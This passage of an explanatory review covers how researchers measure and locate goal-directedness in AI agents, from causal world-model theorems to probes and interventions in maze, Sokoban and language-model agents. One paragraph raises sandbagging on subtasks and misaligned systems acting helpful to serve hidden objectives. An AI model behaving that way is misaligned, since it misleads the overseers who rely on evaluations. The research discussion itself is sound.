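- Adaptation: a policy that maps each input to a fixed action responds to its inputs, but the mapping never changes. Whether the policy counts as adaptive depends on which of these the observer has in mind.

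Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument, and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a proof of their claim as next steps. The term "frame" comes from physics, where two observers in relative motion disagree about a ball's speed but can use a formula to convert one measurement into the other. No comparable formula converts a judgement about agency from one choice of variables to another. The theorem about intermediate variables provides a small part of what such a conversion would need. It says that MEG cannot fall when the observer moves from the target to the variables that carry all the agent's influence over it.

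Frame-dependence also leaves the observer less freedom than it may seem to. Abel and colleagues describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be used to select one. As with Dennett's intentional stance, the observer chooses only the frame, and another observer who fixes the same variables and rival hypotheses will get the same score. Someone who says that a network has a goal should therefore say which variables the goal concerns and what the alternative explanation is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes its title from the bolder view that the observer, rather than the system, supplies the goal.

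### Unable or unwilling?

If the 0.8 mouse cannot see the cheese and always follows its nose, which is right four times in five, it is doing as well as it can, yet its MEG score is 0.19 out of a possible 0.69. The score rises to 0.69 if the observer adds the smell to the causal model as what the mouse observes when it decides, because the mouse always follows the smell. It is easy to think of including smell for a mouse, but much harder to list everything that might limit a language model's performance.

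Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure the limits instead. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of capabilities − random return)

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

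It is hard to estimate how well a model could do on a task if it made full use of its abilities. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that split into subtasks, tested each model on the subtasks separately, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part equally well there. The tasks took place in a text version of Blocksworld, in which the model moves blocks by typing commands. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, which averaging four readings would halve.

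In the information-gathering task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. With four blocks, for example, two chosen at random might make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two one of 17 cm. If the model's measuring errors would still let it average 16.8 cm, but its actual towers average 16.35 cm, its score is (16.35 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.75. In a second task, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it had to build those towers while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted the updates. The last task combined all of this, with blocks of unknown height.

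Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 random seeds for each task. They used 10,000 simulations per setting to estimate how well a model would perform if it fully used its capabilities. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took none. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm. In another run, the same model measured the two tallest of four blocks four times each and built the best possible tower.

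A model's goal-directedness score could differ from its performance. No model did the building task with interruptions perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well within the larger task as when building was the only task. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when building was the only task but no better than the others at the whole task, so its score was lower. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across the four tasks. It also largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, except for the Gemini models. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its information gathering somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it worse.

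Longer conversations explain only part of the models' shortfall on the larger tasks. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single long conversation, the models generally performed better than on the undivided task. Judging from the logs, the models also mostly seemed able to see how the parts fit together, although on three of the four tasks all the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

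The results cover only the goal stated in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish promptly, and it could skip measurements for that reason. A low score therefore shows that something other than ability limited the model, possibly a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. The best models of early 2025 were already close to the maximum score on these small tasks, so harder tasks would be needed to distinguish between today's models.

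Their method also relies on models doing their best on the subtasks. A model that deliberately underperformed on every subtask would appear fully dedicated but low in ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the related concern that a capable system with misaligned objectives may behave helpfully because doing so serves those objectives, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of its goals as its abilities grow. The paper combines behavioural tests with an analysis of the model's internal representations. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise proposes interventions to distinguish systems that have a mechanism for storing a goal from those that only appear to have a goal.

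## Does success across many situations require a model of the world?

A system that succeeds in one situation may have learned only a single useful habit, but to keep succeeding when somebody changes how its surroundings work, it seems to need some knowledge of what causes what. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. If an agent with a known utility function does well enough across a large family of changes, an observer can work out an approximate causal model of its environment from its choices alone.

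### What the causal theorem assumes

The causal model in this theorem includes variables, arrows between them, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An *intervention* changes how one variable gets its value and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Levine uses smoke to show how intervening differs from observing. Seeing smoke makes a fire more likely, but making smoke with a smoke machine does not.

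In the theorem the agent makes a single decision and receives some utility. Richens and Everitt assume the following:

- The observer knows the utility function and which variables it depends on.
- The decision does not alter the variables that feed the utility. A weather forecast qualifies, because forecasting rain does not cause it. The mouse's move on the grid does not, because it changes where the mouse is.
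- The agent does well under every *local intervention*, which sets a variable to a constant or transforms it by a fixed rule, such as swapping 0 and 1. It also does well under every random mixture of these, and when the experimenter masks some of its observations.
- No single policy is best in every version of the environment.

The experimenter tells the agent which intervention is in force. Coping with an unannounced change is at least as hard, so it requires at least as much knowledge.

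*Regret* is the gap between the best achievable expected utility and that of the agent's policy. If the regret is zero under every intervention, the agent's choices exactly determine the arrows and probabilities for all the variables that influence the utility. If the regret is at most δ, the error in each probability is at most some γ(δ), which is zero at δ = 0 and grows in proportion to δ for small δ. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to compute low-regret policies.

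The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average, and so does not affect the choices of an agent that maximises that average.

### Reading beliefs from a change of treatment

Suppose a doctor wants to cure patients and has two treatments. Treatment A cures with probability 0.9 if a hidden variable H is 1, and with probability 0.2 if H is 0. Treatment B cures with probability 0.5 whatever the value of H. An experimenter sets H to 1 with probability α, tells the doctor the value of α, and observes which treatment the doctor prescribes. The expected cure rate of A is 0.2 + 0.7α, so an optimal doctor prescribes A when α is above 3/7 (about 0.43) and B when it is below.

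Now suppose the observer knows that B cures half of all patients but knows nothing about A. Let a and b be the cure rates that the doctor attributes to A when H is 1 and when H is 0. The switch at 3/7 gives one equation:

(3/7)a + (4/7)b = 0.5

This does not determine a and b, because a doctor who believed the rates were 0.7 and 0.35 would switch at the same point. The observer needs further equations, which Richens and Everitt obtain by mixing an unknown situation with one whose outcome is certain.

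To fit the theorem, we treat "A would cure this patient" and "B would cure this patient" as variables in the environment, which the experimenter can set. The utility is 1 if the chosen treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. For a fraction q of patients, the experimenter sets H to 1 and stops B from working. For the rest, the experimenter stops A from working and makes B certain to work. The doctor knows q but not which group a patient belongs to, so A's expected cure rate is qa and B's is 1 − q. The doctor is indifferent when these are equal, which gives a = (1 − q)/q. Repeating the experiment with other settings gives the other probabilities.

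| What the experimenter does in the share q | Doctor switches at q = | Cure rate recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Sets H to 1 and blocks B | 0.526 | 0.9 for A |
| Sets H to 0 and blocks B | 0.833 | 0.2 for A |
| Leaves H alone and blocks B | 0.709 | 0.41 for A |
| Blocks A and leaves B alone (A always works in the rest) | 0.667 | 0.5 for B |

The first two rows differ, so setting H changes whether A works, and the model needs an arrow from H to A's success. A correlation alone would not produce this difference, because the experimenter set H from outside. In the third row, the cure rate of 0.41 equals 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3, so H is naturally 1 in 30% of patients. The observer can then intervene on the causes of H, and then on their causes, in the same way. Nobody, including the doctor, has to observe H at any stage.

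Masking deals with variables that matter only as evidence. Suppose H also causes a rash, which has no effect on whether a treatment works. The rash still influences a good doctor's choice because it is a clue to H. The experimenter can hide every other clue to find out how strongly the doctor connects the rash with H.

A doctor who makes small mistakes may not switch at exactly the best point. In the first row, a doctor with regret of up to 0.02 may switch anywhere between q = 0.516 and q = 0.537, so the observer can only tell that a is between 0.86 and 0.94. Doubling the permitted regret roughly doubles that range, to between 0.83 and 0.98. If the ranges for H = 1 and H = 0 overlapped, the observer could not be sure that H had any effect and would leave out the arrow. The recovered model may therefore lack weak causal links, but it contains no false ones.

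Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. Their simulated agents chose at random whenever the worse option stayed within the permitted regret. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options, the method still found the correct direction of causation in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the agents were built from the correct answers, the test shows that the method tolerates mistakes, but not that trained networks meet the theorem's conditions.

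No real system meets the requirement to perform well under every local intervention on every relevant variable, although Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would reveal a less complete model. The method also requires unlimited exact queries to the policy. Levine's list of open problems includes how many experiments an observer would need if each one yielded only a sampled action. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to decisions that alter the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper titled "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation".

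The theorem also does not establish where the agent's knowledge comes from. A doctor could find the better treatment in each new population by trial and error, and would then have learned some of the causal knowledge from those trials. Only an agent that succeeds at once, without retraining, must have had the knowledge beforehand. The need for causal knowledge limits what training can achieve. A classifier that has only seen how often certain symptoms and diseases occur together generally cannot tell which causes which, so without further assumptions no training method can make it robust to every change in either.

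### Many goals instead of many environments

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has rules that never change and finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other. The unknown quantities are the *transition probabilities*, the probabilities that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

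The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. The agent must also handle sequences of these goals and choices between sequences. For example, a cleaning robot may have to clean the kitchen and living room in either order, then return to its charger. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, which is three for the robot. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability.

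To extract a transition probability, the observer offers the agent a choice of two bets. Take the mouse on ice, which lands on the right-hand square with probability p = 0.75 when it steps right from the middle. Its goal is to do one of the following:

- Move left first, then step right from the middle 20 times in all, landing on the right at most k times.
- Move right first, then do the same, landing on the right more than k times.

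The first move shows which bet the mouse has taken. With k = 14, the first bet can succeed with probability 0.38 and the second with 0.62, so an optimal mouse moves right. With k = 15, the probabilities are 0.59 and 0.41, so it moves left. The switch at 15 out of 20 suggests that p is about 0.75. The observer needs only the mouse's first move for each value of k.

A less competent mouse gives a less precise answer. If it is guaranteed only half the best achievable success rate (δ = 0.5), it may switch at 14, 15 or 16, which gives an estimate between 0.70 and 0.80. In general, Richens and colleagues prove that

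|estimate − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The square root arises because the number of successes in m attempts typically differs from its average by about √(mp(1 − p)). The two bets are close in probability only within roughly that distance of the average, so a reasonably competent agent must switch bets somewhere in that region. Dividing by m to turn the count into a probability leaves an error proportional to 1/√m, and the depth of the goal is 2m + 1. For the mouse with δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.14 at depth 41 and 0.014 at depth 4,001. Even with δ = 0.9, it is 0.03 at depth 4,001. For nearly optimal agents, the error falls faster, as δ/√n + 1/n.

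Rare events are an exception in practice, because a small absolute error in a low probability can be a large relative error. With 20 attempts, an optimal mouse makes the same choices for every p below about 0.034, so we cannot tell from these bets whether a slip is unlikely or impossible. An agent that pursues goals of limited depth doesn't need to know about such events.

The theorem also fails for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect success at such goals places no limit on any transition probability. If the mouse steps right to reach a square immediately, this shows only that stepping right is at least as likely to work as the alternatives. Both might work with probability 0.9, or both with 0.1. The observer needs something to compare the probability with. Repeated attempts provide that here. In the doctor's case, a single decision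 was enough because the experimenter's adjustable share q provided the comparison.

Richens and colleagues generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption, but a simplified extraction method still worked on average. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200, after which it stopped falling. For agents trained on 500 steps, it was 0.171 at depth 10 and never fell below 0.155. Deeper goals therefore reduced the error only up to a point, presumably because the rest came from what the agents had not learned about the environment.

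These agents learned an explicit model from experience and planned with it, though the extraction method used only their choices. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from agents known to have one, but it is not evidence that networks trained without a model acquire one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the restrictions, that the agent never acts at random and that it sees the whole state. Randomness matters because an agent could hide its knowledge by tossing a coin between the two bets. Such an agent always achieves at least half the best success rate, so the extended theorem requires δ to be below 1/2. With δ = 0.2, the agent must favour the better bet whenever that bet can succeed with probability above 0.625. The observer can then look for the point where the agent's more probable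 first move changes. Cifuentes also shows that far fewer goals are enough, namely choices between two sequences, with an error of order (log n)/n.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to handle new goals. Suppose two features of the state always change together. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing which of them causes the other, because the transition probabilities are the same either way. It needs this knowledge only if somebody intervenes on one of them.

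### Recoverable, but not necessarily stored

Both theorems show that an observer can compute a model from the policy. They do not show that the network stores this model or uses it to act, as Levine and Richens and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a lookup table could list the mouse's best first move for every goal. An observer could find the row where the entry changes from right to left and deduce that p is about 0.75. But the table has no entry for p, and looking up a move involves no planning. *World model* is a loose term, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

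No network could store such a table for deep goals, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A compact internal model is therefore a plausible explanation for success across many situations, but neither theorem includes this argument about size. Evidence that a network stores a model has to come from examining its internals.

Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representations, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues reply that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, and that developers may as well build world-models explicitly. Their theorem supports a weaker conclusion. Developers can still train a network without giving it a model, but if the network succeeds at enough deep goals, its policy must contain the information that a model would.

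This is still more than the representation theorems of economics provide, which can assign beliefs and utilities to an agent whose choices are consistent, even if the beliefs are false. The theorems of Richens and his co-authors assume that the agent actually succeeds, so the model they recover approximates the real environment. If the agent may be mistaken, the observer can instead assume that it acts almost optimally according to its own model, and recover that model by the same procedure. For example, a doctor who wrongly believed that A cures 70% of patients with H = 1 would switch at q = 0.588 instead of 0.526. In either case the observer must know the agent's goal, as the example of the cheese-hating mouse on the ice showed.

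### The good regulator and the thermostat

The idea that control requires a model is much older. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system's behaviour within bounds. Their proof establishes less than the title claims. It shows that an optimal regulator, if it is not unnecessarily complex, responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, which they counted as a model. But the response could be the same in every state, in which case the regulator need not reflect anything about the system.

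*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) replaces Conant and Ashby's notion of a model with one based on beliefs. An observer chooses a *good set* of states in which the goal is satisfied. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay in the good set forever. The observer then attributes to each internal state of the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states that can occur with that internal state. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change consistently with what it does and senses, and that always imply that its goal is satisfied.

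Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on when the temperature falls to 20 and off when it reaches 23. Once running, the room is at 20, 21 or 22 whenever the heater is on, and at 21, 22 or 23 whenever it is off. An observer can treat these two sets of temperatures as the thermostat's two beliefs. For instance, if the heater is on and the sensor reports 23, the thermostat turns the heater off, and its new belief correctly includes 23.

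The theorem covers every good regulator in a setting without randomness because it allows the model to be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its one belief never changes. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change with each clue. The beliefs also depend on the observer's choice of goal and environment, as with Dennett's intentional stance.

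The thermostat's two beliefs work only in a room with a heater. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that the thermostat does not adapt if its heater starts to cool the room. To succeed in both cases, it would need a signal indicating which case it was in, or a way to detect that the temperature was moving in the wrong direction, and it would then have to reverse its rule. The thermostat has no internal state that could record this difference. Nobody can give it a new goal either, such as warming the room to 24°C and then letting it cool to 19°C, without changing its settings.

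## What has been found inside networks that act towards goals?

A network computes its output layer by layer, and the intermediate numbers are its *activations*. Researchers have searched activations for representations of the current state (such as where the cheese is in a maze), for plans (which moves come next), and for goals that they can change while the rest of the network computes how to reach the new goal.

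### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a small decoder that researchers train on a network's activations. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations h at some layer, and label each recording with a fact, such as which side the cheese is on. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score, wₖ · h, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain that fact in an easily readable form.

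The network may not use the information a probe finds, however. The mouse that trained with cheese always in the right-hand corner could have learned "go to the cheese" or "go right". In either case, when its network receives a picture of the grid, a probe will probably find the cheese's position in the early layers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a language model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, yet counting in twos takes no planning. A probe with many parameters can also work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the activations.

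In a *causal intervention*, the researcher changes a network's activations while keeping the input the same, and observes what the network does. *Ablation* sets activations to zero, *patching* copies them from a run on a different input, and *steering* adds a chosen vector to them. Suppose we patch in the activations that encode the cheese's position from a run with the cheese on the left. A mouse that seeks cheese will turn left, while a mouse that has learned to go right will still go right. This tests whether behaviour depends on the representation, which a probe cannot do.

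Interventions need controls too, because damaging a network also changes its behaviour. The behaviour has to change in the way the new content predicts, and random edits of the same size should not have the same effect. In *ManipScope* (2026), replacing a robot-control network's internal representations with those from a run with a different instruction altered the robot's predicted actions, but did not clearly turn them towards the other instruction's goal.

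### A movable destination

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network in almost the same situation as the mouse. The network, which is tiny by today's standards at 3.5 million parameters, guides an agent through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point of choice predicted its choice with 82% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps, so nearby cheese attracted the agent even when the path to it was long.

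About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called *channels*, each of which roughly mirrors the maze. In eleven of them, Mini and colleagues saw high activations wherever the cheese was. They replaced the values in these channels with values from other mazes. The most probable move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. When they raised just one of the 32,768 activations, the agent often ignored the real cheese and headed for the corresponding part of the maze. This edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than any edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese as well.

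An experimenter can therefore change this agent's destination, at least partly, without altering the parts of the network that find the route. Mini and colleagues call the eleven channels a goal representation, but one could equally call them a belief about where the cheese is, so the ambiguity between goals and beliefs found in behavioural tests remains. Editing the channels changes where the agent heads but does not make it prefer something other than cheese.

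### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without any built-in model of how moves change the board. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one moment to the next, and it performs three rounds of computation, or *ticks*, before each move. Each of its three layers has 32 activations for every square of the 8 × 8 board.

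For each square, one linear probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. These probes did far better than probes that took the board itself as input. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

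The agent builds its routes over several ticks, extending several at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route turns out to be blocked, the agent replaces it with a longer one. If the agent has to stand still for five steps before it starts, it gets 15 extra ticks, during which the decoded plan predicts its later actions steadily better.

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route.

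| Layer edited | Long walk | Long walk, random vectors | Long push | Long push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

An edit counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level. The experiment therefore changed the agent's plan but not its goal, the reverse of what happened in the maze.

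*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses the internals of another network of the same design and finds its plan without using probes. Parts of the plan are carried by 59 of the network's 96 channels, called *path channels*. In the simplest of these, a high activation at a square means that a box or the agent will move in a particular direction from there. Some channels represent later moves, so the plans for two boxes can cross the same square at different times.

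Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of path channels, chosen at random, cut it by 41.3%. Editing the channels for box movement made the agent take a different move, chosen by the researchers, in 86% of cases. Editing those for agent movement did so in 53%. Edits based on earlier probes worked in 83% and 21% of cases, respectively. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that those probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

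The researchers worked out from the network's weights how it forms a plan. The network first marks a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets. Connections between neighbouring squares then extend these marks into paths, and other connections let a path turn. Obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along a path and erase its last stretch so that an alternative can form. Where two paths for the same box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections that do this, both paths stayed active. When they strengthened the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, an agent that had trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level.

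These connections encode which square each move leads to, so the network's weights store part of a world-model. The theorems about capable agents could not establish this.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They liken the strength of a path's activations to an estimate of its value, which differs from the training reward. Training deducted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the path channels do not encode a path's length. The agent prefers short paths only because they connect to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. The evidence for search is strong, but the evidence for a separate goal is weaker because the edits changed how the agent reached the targets and did not give it a different goal.

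The same kind of claim has less support when researchers have not intervened on the network. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained recurrent agents to find food and water and avoid predators on a 96 × 96 grid. A decoder could predict an agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead from its activations, which they consider a strong indicator of planning. But this result is only a correlation, and an agent with regular habits would be predictable without planning. The agents spent much of their time travelling between food patches they had already found, and training required them to keep track of their own position.

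### Words chosen in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, so rhyming is a small test of whether it prepares for a word it has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for calling this planning. The first, *forward planning*, is that a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. The second, *backward planning*, is that the same representation also shapes the words leading up to the later word.

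*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's researchers found signs of both in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had started the second, its activations already included a component for "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that component, the model tended to end on a different rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit", which also changed the middle of the line. They could also insert "green", which does not rhyme, and the model would end the line with it. As in the maze, the experimenter changes the destination and the model still reaches it. The evidence came from a small number of examples in one closed model.

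Maar and colleagues tested whether models plan rhymes in advance, using 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the difference between a model's average activations on lines with one rhyme and on lines with another, and added it to the activations at a single token. This steered the model towards the other rhyme and often changed the words before it. In one model, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the earlier words led towards the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in the final word again. The model produced the planned rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that such planning is universal, even in small models.

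In most of these models, though, the edit works at the last word of the first line. That word sets the rhyme, so an edit there may only change what the second line has to rhyme with. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) therefore examines the line break that follows it. Linear probes could decode the coming rhyme there in the largest models of three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. Yet patching the line break redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of attempts. In that model, patching five *attention heads*, components that carry information from one token to another, achieved about three-quarters of the effect. In the other models, patching the line break did almost nothing, while patching the rhyme word worked well, so these models apparently did not use the rhyme information at the line break.

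Hanna and Ameisen used a shorter test. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. Components that represent the coming noun were active before the model wrote the article. Setting their activations to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had failed, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On rhyming couplets, however, they found little backward planning, even in the larger models.

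That conflicts with the claim that planning is universal, but the methods differ. Maar and colleagues steer a model with an average over many lines, whereas Hanna and Ameisen trace what individual components do when the model is not steered. A model that can follow an inserted plan may not make one of its own. Even the positive results concern only plans for a word or a line of verse, not goals that last through a long task.

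### A language model finds its way across a grid

Agents built on language models act over many steps, which makes them a better test of lasting goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on grids written out as text. The model could see the whole grid and had to reach a goal square by the shortest route, one move at a time. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on a side, with six densities of wall, from open floors to mazes without loops.

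The model's moves became less accurate as the task became harder. On the smallest grids, 97% of them lay on a shortest route, compared with 79% on the largest. Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grids, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference over 300 pairs of grids. This suggests that the model was responding to the structure of the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

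Keys influenced the model's moves even when they did not help it reach the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it, whereas a random move on an open floor approaches a given square about half the time. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of them, compared with 76% in the same grids without a key. The researchers suggest that the model learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained how keys open doors even when the grid had no door.

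Next, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to write out its reasoning. Given the activations and a pair of coordinates, each probe classified the cell as wall, open floor, the agent, the goal or outside the grid. A small neural network classified about 70% of cells correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The reconstructed map tends to mark several neighbouring cells as the goal, but the most likely goal cell is on average less than two steps from the true position. Walls are reconstructed least accurately. The map's accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards.

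Some of the model's mistakes might come from a blurred map, just as the pizza drone's mistakes come from a faulty one. The researchers therefore worked out which moves would have been best if the decoded map had been correct.

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | none made |
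| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 58% of the mistaken moves would have been correct if the grid had matched the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures come from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness. In the table, however, the real grid predicts the moves better than the decoded map at all but one density, so some errors in the map probably come from the probe rather than the model. Chance may also account for part of the 58%. With few walls, two of the four directions often shorten the route, so a slightly wrong map can easily make a wrong move look right. In a maze, usually only one direction does, and the decoded map justifies far fewer mistakes there.

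Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.5% using those from after, compared with 25% for random guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, it did better with the activations from before reasoning, getting all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would get 0.1%, but real routes often continue in the same direction, so a decoder can beat that figure without finding much of a plan. Reasoning seems to replace a rough representation of the grid and route with a clearer one of the next move.

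The interventions were less successful. The researchers patched activations from one grid into another, using pairs that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves. Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once did change it, but replacing every layer's activations for the grid's text is close to giving the model a different grid. The study therefore shows that the model's representations of the state and of a short, coarse plan correlate with its behaviour, but it does not isolate a goal that an experimenter can change.

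### Values that do not decide the action

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models on 5 × 5 grids in which the model saw only the four neighbouring cells at each step and had to remember the rest. The models often went back and forth between the same cells. The researchers calculated the distance to the goal that would remain after each possible move, using only the part of the map seen so far, and trained a linear probe to rank the moves by that distance.

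The probe for GPT-OSS-20B picked the best move in over 99% of situations, while the model itself did so in 62%. Across the three models, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34% to 58% of situations, and the reverse happened in less than 2%. The probes also succeeded where the best move was a detour away from the goal, so they were not relying only on the goal's direction. On a simulated shopping site, where the value of a click depended on how well the eventual purchase matched the instructions, the gap between probe and model was smaller but still large. A poor choice therefore does not show that a model lacks the information to make a better one.

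Steering along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects. Luo and colleagues got better results by measuring how the activations change when the value of an action changes, and adding that change instead. The two directions can differ even in a network with two activations. Suppose a rise in value raises both activations equally, but the second also carries unrelated noise. The best probe uses only the first activation, because it is free of noise. If later layers use only the second, adding the probe's direction has no effect on the choice, but adding the measured change alters it because that also raises the second activation.

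Using the probe to detect poor choices and the natural change to correct them raised the larger Qwen model's average reward on the shopping site from 0.358 to 0.452. Because the two directions differ, the network may still be using the information a probe detects when steering along the probe's direction has no effect, but in a form that the edit did not change.

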